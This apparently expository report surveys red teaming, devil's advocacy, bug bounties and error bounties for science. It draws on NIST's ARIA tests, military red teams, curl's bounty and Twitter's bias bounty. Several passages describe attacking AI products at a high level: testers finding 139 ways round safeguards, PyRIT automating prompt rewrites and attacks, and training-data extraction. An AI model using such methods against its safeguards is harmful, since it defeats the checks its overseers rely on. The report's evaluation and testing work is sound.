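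ARIA had a public red-team stage in the autumn of 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join and that 457 people enrolled. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, using AI products for office work submitted by four companies or other model owners. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways to get round the products' safeguards, but the government did not publish the study, reportedly for political reasons.

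The organisers picked the best attackers, so the figure of 139 is a poor guide to what an ordinary office worker would encounter. None of these public exercises tested a system that grants loans or screens job applicants, so their results can't show how many flaws a red team would find in one.

### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's ARIA exercise is more informative than a count of flaws because it tested the same applications in three ways. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning journeys. NIST chose these harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones, so a plot twist, for example, represented private or dangerous information.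 It is not yet known whether a chatbot that reveals plot twists would also reveal private information such as medical records.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that field testing has an advantage over fixed benchmarks because nobody can easily anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers.

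NIST published example scores for three applications. The scores measure the risk that an application is not valid or reliable, from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest).

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, journey planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. A different kind of test gave the worst score for each application: red teaming for the journey planner, field testing for the television guide, and model testing for the meal planner. An organisation that had used only red teaming would have given the meal planner 3.39 and would not have seen the 6.30 from model testing.

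The requests themselves may explain the high score. NIST's list of fixed prompts for meal planning has only eight entries, and several are awkward. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and others concern a nut allergy and coeliac disease. People planning their own meals may rarely have made such requests.

The overall score also depends on how the results are combined. In all three examples, it equals the worst of the three results, so the meal planner gets 6.30. An average would have given it 4.16. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of scoring doesn't yet have good methods for capturing uncertainty, so it is better suited to describing a model than to comparing it with others. The gap between 3.39 and 2.80 could easily be noise. The gap between 6.30 and 2.80 deserves investigation, but it doesn't establish which test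 was right.

Judging the conversations was difficult too. Four annotators made 964 risk assessments. In 741 of them they reached the question of whether the chatbot had broken its rules, and in 111 of those (15 per cent) they couldn't tell. Field testers rated the meal planner's risk at 2.03 on average, and the annotators rated it at 3.56. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but users may well miss errors that a trained reader would catch. Similarly, an applicant refused by the lender may never learn that the software misread a payslip.

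Even the field tests did not measure consequences. NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they had cooked it or how it turned out. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* describes the programme as exploratory, so the scores are best treated as exploratory too.

### Whether the repairs worked

There is much less evidence that red-teaming measurably improves AI systems than that it finds flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found no standard for reporting improvements after an exercise. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models, but they give no failure rates from before and after. Fixing a flaw in one company's product may also leave it in another's. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed the weakness,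 but Google later released models that had it too.

The lender could easily measure how well its repairs work. Suppose its testers make 400 difficult payslips and divide them at random into two sets of 200. The software misreads 40 in each. The engineers see only the first set and use it to improve the software, which then misreads 4 payslips in the first set and 25 in the second. Errors have fallen by 90 per cent in the first set but by only about 38 per cent in the second, and the smaller figure is the better guide to how much the repairs will help with other payslips of the same kind.

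The lender should also run 1,000 ordinary payslips through both versions. If the old version wrongly sends 10 for a manual check and the new one wrongly sends 30, the repair makes 20 more honest applicants in every thousand wait. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often difficult payslips arrive, which the lender can check in its records.

### What automation changes

Automated red teaming uses software to write test cases, submit them and score the results. Microsoft built a free tool called PyRIT that can rewrite a prompt in many ways, hold a long conversation with the model under test and use another model to score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT let their team cover more risks than manual testing could. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps them estimate how often a particular failure occurs. They still rely on people to choose which risks matter,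 and on specialists to judge answers about subjects such as medicine.

The practitioners in China were less satisfied with automated tools. Of the 15 people in the main part of Ren and colleagues' study, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available, complaining of inaccurate results and a poor fit with their work. Those tools predate the paper's publication in November 2025, so the complaints may be out of date. One interviewee did use AI for a narrower task. Good examples of misinformation were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions, and his whole team adopted the method.

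It is hard to say how much money automation saves, because none of the exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* came with a complete account of its costs. Software clearly makes each attempt cheaper, but somebody may still have to check the results. The lender could generate 10,000 payslips overnight and check them automatically, because the correct income is already stored in the program that printed each payslip. Summaries of borderline files are harder to check. If a judging model flags 500 of them and a loan officer spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 42 hours. The officer also won't see any failures that the judging model misses.

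The appeal route would benefit least. Each test appeal takes an officer's time, and officers who receive hundreds of strange appeals in a week will soon guess that someone is testing them. If the lender judges its red team by the number of cases it tries, the team will have good reason to spend nearly all its effort on payslips.

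## Do red teams improve decisions outside security?

Some red teams imitate an adversary, as the lender's testers do when they forge payslips. Others criticise the reasoning behind a plan or judgement. A critic might ask the lender why branch records should predict how app customers will repay, or why anyone expects loan officers to catch the model's mistakes.

In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) warns against treating war games and red teams as substitutes for each other. Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. War games test a plan against the enemy's likely moves, and a plan can do well in them while resting on a false assumption about allies or supplies. Similarly, a lender's software could catch every forgery and still be unfit for customers who use the lender's app.

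Research on critics is most relevant late in validation, when the lender's managers must judge from the test results whether the system is fit for use. A good critic might improve that judgement. Most of the research measures the quality of people's decisions, so the lender can't use it to estimate how many misread payslips a red team would find.

### Experiments with devil's advocates

Researchers have mostly studied two ways of building disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan and need not offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Researchers usually compare these methods with an "expert" approach, in which people receive one recommendation and no criticism, or with ordinary discussion until everyone agrees.

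In some experiments, researchers gave groups a business problem and rated their recommendations. In others, they asked people to predict a figure from several imperfect clues and scored their accuracy. Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had improved on the expert approach in earlier research.

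It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, while most in the field studies were practising managers with a leader in charge. That might explain the difference, but a field study often can't show what the same managers would have decided without the technique.

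The experiments had problems too. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people heard the arguments affected the results, and questioned how earlier researchers had set up both techniques. A later experiment is more relevant to a company because it studied fast-rising middle managers instead of students (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*). Fjermestad cites it among the evidence that both techniques improve group decisions.

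These experiments also compared a devil's advocate with an expert whom nobody questioned, which is a weak baseline. If the lender's loan officers already argue about every change to the model, a devil's advocate may help less than in the experiments.

### Assigned and sincere disagreement

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate may not believe their own criticism. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low.

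In one version, the third person agreed as well. In the other two, that person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference between those two versions had to come from whether participants thought the speaker was sincere. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

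Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate by measuring the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. In one version, participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position. In another, they knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and in a third they didn't know the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three.

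This is consistent with Schwenk, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. At the lender, if the board tells a manager to argue against the model for an afternoon, that manager is a devil's advocate, while a loan officer who thinks the model is dangerous and says so is a sincere dissenter.

Experiments with working adults have found similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, formed three-person groups from 201 employees and managers. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. They measured each group's bias towards seeking information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

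Better information doesn't guarantee a better decision, so experiments with a correct answer are useful. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups that began with a disagreement did better. An influential 1985 experiment of this type found no benefit from disagreement, so the effect may depend on how the task is set up.

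Klocke (2007) tried to improve such decisions with group exercises about common biases. Afterwards, groups discussed more of their information and favoured their initial preferences less, but their decisions were no better. Real disagreement did improve decisions in groups that had not done the exercises. The lender therefore shouldn't assume that a red team has helped just because the launch meeting was longer and covered more evidence.

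De Dreu and Weingart accept that mild conflict can make people consider other points of view, but they warn that this benefit disappears as conflict intensifies.

If nobody disagrees with a decision, an organisation can't order someone to disagree sincerely. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people spend several days writing pages on why their own decision is wrong, then answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth considers this the closest substitute for a real dissenter.

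### What intelligence agencies tried

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA still judged in a bulletin that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. William Colby, who had become head of US intelligence a month earlier, told his staff to find a regular way of challenging agreed judgements. They tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and had used one three times by November.

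The staff also interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. Many thought colleagues should challenge a judgement while the analysts were still drafting it. Some objected that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows the role is an act. One asked what policymakers could do with an opposing view that the agency had no reason to think correct. The staff noticed that managers generally preferred the options least likely to have any real effect.

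In February 1975, Colby's deputy proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal. The episode shows that managers can agree that a problem exists and still reject every solution that would inconvenience them, but it doesn't test whether a permanent devil's advocate would have improved the agencies' forecasts.

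US intelligence agencies later taught analysts a range of structured techniques, including devil's advocacy. Experiments give some support to devil's advocacy, but this is not independent confirmation because it comes partly from Schwenk's own studies. Experiments also support brainstorming, though five people working alone produce more distinct ideas in total than five people in a room.

A third technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has no such support. Analysts list the possible explanations, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The lack of support is a reason not to judge a review method by how systematic it looks, because this one sounds more rigorous than having someone argue. For example, a lender could fill in a long table of risks without making a better decision about its model.

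### Why military case histories prove little

US commanders turned to red teams after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when they realised their plans had overestimated Iraqi security forces and underestimated sectarian violence. The Army founded a school for red teams in 2004, and within a decade many major commands had adopted similar methods. The school closed in 2021. Gerber reports that many commands kept the teams that imitate the enemy but gave up those that questioned the commands' own reasoning.

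*Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that the Army moved the school's $2.5 million to other priorities. In September 2024, the Army listed only 235 posts for trained red-team members across its active, National Guard and reserve forces. Its planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps equivalent mentions it 61 times. These figures measure how much attention the services gave to red teams, but not whether plans got better when red teams arrived or worse when they left.

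Oren relies on historical examples to argue that red teams work. A retired general credits expert red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division succeed in Panama, and Oren attributes the deception before the Normandy landings to similar thinking. Oren also suggests that red teams could have prevented planning failures in Iraq.

*Red Teaming: Past and Present* (Longbine, 2008) uses the same kind of evidence. It contrasts two successes, Field Marshal Slim's campaign in Burma and T. E. Lawrence's part in the Arab Revolt, with the planning for Iraq. Longbine credits Slim and Lawrence with the "core concepts" of red teaming because they questioned accepted ideas and understood their opponents. This definition is so broad that almost any perceptive commander counts as a red-teamer, and perceptive commanders would probably win more often anyway.

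Cases chosen because they ended well or badly leave out the red-teamed plans that failed and the plans that succeeded without a red team. If 30 out of 40 red-teamed plans succeed, that shows no benefit if 75 out of 100 other plans also succeed, because the rates are the same. Even a difference between the rates could mislead, because commanders who welcome criticism may be better planners to begin with, or headquarters may send red teams to the hardest problems.

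The lender could make a fairer comparison by choosing at random which changes to its lending rules go to a red team. Suppose it plans 40 changes in a year and sends 20 for review. A year later, it has had to reverse four of the reviewed changes and eight of the others. If the reviews made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 30 per cent of the time. Many organisations make too few big decisions in a year to get a clear answer.

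Case histories are more useful for learning how warnings get lost. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Gerber's team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The team's good advice had little effect because the planners, though they accepted that things might turn out differently, had no orders to prepare for that and weren't required to tell the decision-makers. Gerber chose these examples afterwards, so they can't show how often the team was right.

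### Red teams for scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to validating an AI system than debating strategy is, because critics can check the paper's data and code. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a trial on a psychology paper that Nicholas Coles and three co-authors were ready to submit to a journal. From 22 volunteers, the organisers randomly picked five reviewers with different areas of expertise, such as statistics and research design. Each reviewer received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to look for errors.

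The reviewers sent in 107 reports. A neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, read them and the authors' responses and concluded that the reviewers had found 18 different critical issues. Five were major, including two unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation and a wrongly reported statistical test. The organisers gave $100 to charity for each major error and $10 or $20 for each smaller one, a total of $660. With the reviewers' fees, the trial cost $1,660, or $332 per major error, not counting the authors' and arbiter's time.

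The criticism also led Coles and the co-authors to put off submitting the paper and begin a new study to deal with some of the problems. Lakens and Tiokhin point out that the original study would have been much better if someone had raised these problems before it began.

The trial had no comparison group, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that "it can be done". Ordinary, unpaid peer reviewers might have found the same five errors. The authors had also volunteered their paper, so they were probably more willing than most to hear about errors. In interviews, the reviewers said that the charity payments had not motivated them much and that they were happy to find errors for decent pay. *Bounty hunting for blunders*, in The Transmitter, describes a later project called ERROR that pays people to look for mistakes in published papers.

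### Independence, access and a duty to respond

Advocates of red teams often say that critics should be independent. The best support for this comes from the experiments on sincere disagreement, but sincerity is not the same as independence. An employee who helped build the lender's model may have a serious objection to it, and a consultant with no ties to the lender may have no real objection.

Independent critics can also bring their own agenda. In 1976, US intelligence let separately chosen "B teams" reassess its estimates of Soviet power. The teams that studied air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The team that studied Soviet objectives produced a long attack on the official analysts, and someone soon leaked it. If the lender chose only opponents of automated lending for its red team, it would learn little about whether this system was ready.

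There is less evidence about access to decision-makers. In the laboratory experiments, the people who heard the criticism also made the decision, so the experiments couldn't test what happens when a report stops partway up a hierarchy. The main evidence is testimony such as Gerber's. Still, a warning can't influence a manager who never hears it, so an organisation has good reason to guarantee its red team access to decision-makers even without experimental evidence.

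Even critics who have access may get no response. Gerber wants commanders to hear every red team's findings and planners to record why they reject any. The proposal follows a 2015 rule for US intelligence reports, which requires analysts to state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Gerber gives no evidence that the rule improved judgements. In the trial on Coles's paper, the authors responded to the reports and an arbiter ruled on them, but nobody tested whether the paper would have fared worse without that step.

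A duty to respond would at least give the lender a prediction to check. If the red team said that branch records were a poor guide to app customers, the head of credit could still approve the launch, but would have to write down why and predict how many app customers would default. A year later, the lender could compare that prediction with the actual number of defaults.

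## How do bug bounties work, and do they work outside software?

A bounty pays only for flaws that the organisation accepts, so the organisation has to publish what it will accept and then check reports from strangers.

### From published rules to payment

Suppose the lender opens a bounty on its payslip reader. It first publishes a scope, which lists what hunters may and may not test. The lender could let them upload invented payslips to a test copy of the reader, but forbid them from accessing customers' files or deceiving branch staff.

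A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a price list. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's, which sets a maximum reward for each type of flaw. The maximum is highest for products where an attack could do harm worldwide. Google's reviewers decide the actual payment, and may pay less for an attack that works only in special conditions and more for a very good report.

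A hunter who finds a possible flaw sends in a report explaining it. Staff then triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they already know about it. At Google, most reports don't lead to a bug that a product team has to fix.

If two hunters find the same flaw, usually only the first to report it earns a reward. Otherwise a hunter could share each discovery with ten friends and collect eleven payments. But as Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good*, when a company is slow to repair a reported flaw, other hunters can still find it and will earn nothing for it.

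Hunters normally agree to keep a flaw secret for a while so that the organisation can fix it before attackers learn about it. They may then publish the details.

Many organisations run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne. Public programmes are open to everyone, while private ones admit only invited hunters. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

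### Many searchers and falling returns

The main argument for inviting so many people to look for flaws is that they search differently. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized the idea as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." One hunter might try payslips in unusual currencies, while another might look for ways to hide text in a scanned image.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) compared the number of hunters with the number of bugs found, using records from 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. Programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This doesn't prove that recruiting more hunters would have the same effect, because programmes with many easy bugs may also attract more hunters.

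Each hunter soon ran out of bugs to find. In a single programme, going from one bug to ten multiplied a hunter's total reward by about 25 but divided the chance of getting that far by about 71, so the expected payoff fell by almost two-thirds. Across all the programmes a hunter took part in, the same step multiplied the reward by 17 and divided the chance by only 11, so the expected payoff rose by about half. These estimates leave out the hunter's time, but they suggest that hunters do better by moving to a new programme than by continuing to search an old one.

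Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch and then a long decline. On average, the rate of discovery fell to about 40 per cent of its earlier level with each tenfold increase in the time since launch. Sridhar and Ng also found that valid reports become rarer as a programme ages, though adding new software to the scope may slow the decline.

The two studies disagree about whether new programmes draw reports away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that they do. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect in a larger dataset, which is a reason to doubt the earlier finding. They also object that companies may launch programmes because they see others receiving many reports. This objection is weak, because such behaviour would tend to hide a loss of reports rather than create the appearance of one.

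If the lender's bounty receives 40 valid reports in its first month and four in its twelfth, the lender can't tell from the reports alone whether its software has become safer or the hunters have left for a newer programme.

### Can a reward measure security?

Maillart and colleagues credit Schechter with the idea that competition for rewards can reveal how secure an organisation's software is. Suppose the lender offers $1,000 for a way to get a forged payslip past its reader, and nobody claims it. The lender then raises the offer by $1,000 a month until someone reports a method at $8,000. If hunters report a flaw as soon as the reward covers their work, $8,000 is a rough estimate of what it costs to find one. A rival lender that had to pay only $2,000 would have a less secure system.

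Ozment developed this into an auction in which the reward starts at R₀ and grows by a fixed amount ε each period. A hunter who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but somebody else may report it first. The organisation has to choose R₀ and ε without knowing how much work it will take to find the next flaw or how many people are looking.

An unclaimed reward is also hard to interpret, because the flaw may take more work to find than the reward is worth, or no qualified person may have looked. Hunters who search for fun or reputation may accept rewards worth less than their work, which would make the software look weaker than it is. Even a perfect price would measure only how hard the next flaw is to find, not how often honest applicants run into one.

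### Do higher rewards buy better reports?

Sridhar and Ng used more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes from 2014 to 2020 to estimate how much higher rewards increase the number of valid reports. They found a median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that doubling the reward would bring only 10 to 20 per cent more reports. They concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty.

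Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells these programmes. The analysis also had no measure of severity, so it couldn't show whether higher rewards brought in more serious flaws.

In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left its lowest tier unchanged. Google's records show that over the next six months, the average payment per bug rose by 177 per cent and the number of bugs rose by 37 per cent, from about 35 to 48 a month. That gives an elasticity of 0.2, close to the earlier estimate.

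But the number of reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of about 1.3, although the margin of error runs from 0.4 to 5.4. Bugs in the most sensitive products increased by three a month. The elasticity for bugs that reviewers rated as high or critical severity was only about 0.24, so the benefit depends on which measure of value Google cares about.

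The number of new hunters hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products for other reasons, and that a few professionals go where the pay is best. A lender that raises its rewards should therefore hope to attract a few experts rather than many new hunters.

Wang and colleagues, who did the research at Google, chose a period in which they knew of no major changes at competing programmes, but they can't rule out other causes. They also couldn't tell whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs. Earlier studies, including one by Finifter and colleagues (2013), had measured hunters' output, but Wang and colleagues thought those studies provided little evidence of what caused it.

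### The cost of checking reports

Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis of public programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, another platform, that put the average cost at $85,000 a year, less than the cost of hiring two software engineers in Britain. The average programme found 156 different vulnerabilities. If it found them in one year, each cost about $545. But the cost estimate left out platform fees, programme management and staff time spent on triage.

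Triage can cost more than the rewards. Suppose the lender pays an average reward of r for each valid report, spends c on checking each report, and finds that a fraction v of reports are valid. It has to check 1/v reports on average to confirm one flaw, so each confirmed flaw costs r + c/v. With a reward of $1,000 and a checking cost of $200, that is about $2,300 if 15 per cent of reports are valid and $5,000 if only 5 per cent are.

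### What happened to curl's bounty

curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, saw its valid-report rate fall by about that much. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Stenberg (2026) tells the story of its bounty in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts.

The bounty began on HackerOne in April 2019, with money from a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty. By the time it closed, hunters had reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and earned over $100,000, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. For years, more than 15 per cent of reports were valid. In 2025 the rate fell below 5 per cent, and Stenberg blamed a flood of worthless reports written with AI. He also suspected that hunters had already found the easy flaws.

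In a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg described one of the fake reports. The report claimed to show an attack on curl and included a convincing record from a debugging tool, but it named a function that did not exist, and the record was invented. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg called a "pipe dream" that led people to label every report critical.

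The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It also banned offenders, who could open new accounts. Some suggested charging a small fee for each report, but Stenberg thought international payments would be a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that the change might not make much difference. Later that month he reported that the flood had largely dried up. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's system didn't suit it, but it did not bring back the rewards.

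Then good reports began to arrive in large numbers. By mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg thought their quality was higher than ever. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. It expected the year's total of published vulnerabilities to reach 30 before the end of June.

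Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one minor problem in its first scan of curl's code, so the record also shows that one disappointing search proves little. However, the most recent flaw that curl rated as high severity dates from October 2023.

The improvement in curl's reports after it stopped paying for them can't be credited to that change alone, because curl also changed platforms twice within about a month and AI tools were improving at the same time. Money may have made curl's problem worse, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a flood of reports. HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three open-source projects that also paid. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered rewards said that its reports had increased by 600 per cent.

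The case shows that a project can receive many valid reports without paying for them, but not that every organisation can. A programmer who finds a flaw in curl has helped to protect billions of devices and can mention it in a job application, whereas finding a flaw in the lender's payslip reader brings no such prestige.

Triage still took a lot of time when the reports were better. Stenberg had to verify each claim, write a fix, work out when the error had entered the code and draft a public warning. This took up almost all his working days, and his wife became worried about his hours. With no rewards to pay, r in the formula is zero, but c can still be more than a small team can handle. Before it opens a bounty, the lender should estimate how many good reports its staff could process each week.

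### Bounties for scientific errors

Companies have started to offer bounties for finding unsafe AI behaviour, but the best-documented attempts outside software offer them for finding errors in scientific papers. The largest is ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research). According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, it has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs and runs from February 2024 to January 2028. One of its aims is to find out whether paying people to look for errors is worth the cost.

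Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) reports that a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a highly cited psychology paper, including its data and code, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on the worst consequences of the errors. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project planned to review 100 papers on a total budget of 2,500 francs per paper, so it could not afford to pay the largest bonus often.

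ERROR had trouble finding participants from the start. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Most of the others didn't reply, and some no longer had their data. Suitable reviewers were scarce too, because they needed the right technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors. Many were doctoral students or junior researchers, who could damage their careers by criticising senior colleagues.

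Elson (2025), who leads ERROR, reports in *The ERROR project* that the team had published four reviews by July 2025. At an even pace, it would have published about 35 by then. One of the four found an error that affected a core conclusion of a paper by Hehman and colleagues (2018), which linked police killings to regional racial bias in the United States. ERROR (2025) recommended that the researchers seek a correction and praised their willingness to have their work examined.

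One serious error in four papers is too small a sample to estimate how common such errors are in psychology. Researchers who have kept their data and welcome scrutiny may also make fewer errors than those who refuse. Because the reviewed authors agreed to take part, it isn't yet known whether the project's approach would work on authors who don't want a review.

The first review shows that a check can miss errors. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, checked 10 per cent of the earlier studies surveyed in the paper and found only minor errors. The paper's author, Jan Wessel, then had trainees check all the studies again. They found further mistakes and made some new ones, The Transmitter reports. Wessel later calculated a 96 per cent chance that at least one error remained in the data.

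ERROR calls itself a bug bounty, but like a hired red team, it chooses a reviewer for each paper and pays them even if the paper turns out to be sound. This costs more than paying only for errors, but the record then includes sound papers too, so ERROR may eventually be able to estimate how common errors are among the papers it checks.

Ruben Arslan, who helps to run ERROR and was the arbiter in the trial on Coles's paper, has also offered bounties for errors in his own research. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he set aside €2,500. A coding error that changes a number in a paper but no conclusion earns €50, and one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract earns €400. Only the first person to report an error is paid, and anyone else who finds it gets a beer.

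Arslan also offers only a beer for a missing citation, although he thinks a missing citation can be serious. He kept the reward small because people can argue endlessly about whether a citation was necessary, and he didn't want to give either side a reason to bargain. The lender would have the same problem. It could pay $500 for a misread payslip without much argument, because the correct income is printed on the page. If it offered $5,000 for proof that its credit model treats contract workers unfairly, it would probably spend more time arguing about what counts as unfair than checking the evidence.

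### Who pays for the searches that find nothing?

A bounty looks cheap partly because the organisation doesn't pay for unsuccessful work. Ellis and Stevens criticise this arrangement in *Bounty Everything*, which draws on more than 40 interviews with hunters and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute. They describe bounty hunting as piecework without the job security or access that a company's own security staff have. They also warn that a badly designed bounty can help companies keep releasing unfinished software and leave workers in insecure jobs to find the faults.

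One reply is that hunters choose this work and like its flexibility. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that the vast majority work part-time and that 27 per cent are full-time students. They also take the low elasticity as a sign that money isn't the main attraction.

The figures on part-time work are reasonable evidence that most hunters don't depend on bounties for a living. The elasticity is much weaker evidence, because a hunter may need the money badly and still be unable to find twice as many flaws when the reward doubles. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) object that most research relies on programmes' own records, which show what hunters produced but not their motives or difficulties. Wang and colleagues note that when Akgul and colleagues asked hunters directly, rewards were among the most important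 motives.

Average earnings can be misleading too. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, a record. The average is about $24,000 per person, but it excludes everyone who searched and earned nothing. In the programme that Wang and colleagues studied, the vast majority of newcomers never found a bug that Google had to fix.

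Organisations can also change the reward after the hunter has done the work. In May 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, cut its payment for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) describes a hunter who had reported a medium-severity flaw months earlier, when such flaws earned $1,843. The programme had a backlog, and by the time it paid, the rate was $297.

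Google occasionally offers grants, but these often go to hunters who have already done well. The lender could instead pay 20 hunters $500 each to spend a day testing its payslip reader, plus a bonus for every confirmed flaw. The hunters would have to record each payslip they tried. The lender would spend $10,000 even if they found nothing, but it would know how many attempts had failed and which kinds of payslip nobody had tested.

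## Can bounties find bias and unsafe behaviour in AI systems?

Before the lender offers a bounty for proof that its credit model is unfair, it has to decide what would count as proof. Twitter had to make a similar decision in 2021, when it ran the first known bounty for bias in an AI system.

### Twitter's bounty

Twitter used an AI model to predict which point in a photograph would catch the eye, then cropped the preview around that point. In September 2020 a user showed that the software cut Barack Obama out of a picture that also showed a white politician, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model treated some groups unfairly, and in May 2021 the company began to show ordinary photographs uncropped.

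The bounty ran for a week from 30 July 2021. Twitter (2021) released the model and the cropping code and asked outsiders to find harms that its own tests had missed. Each entrant had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered and supply code that the four judges could use to reproduce it.

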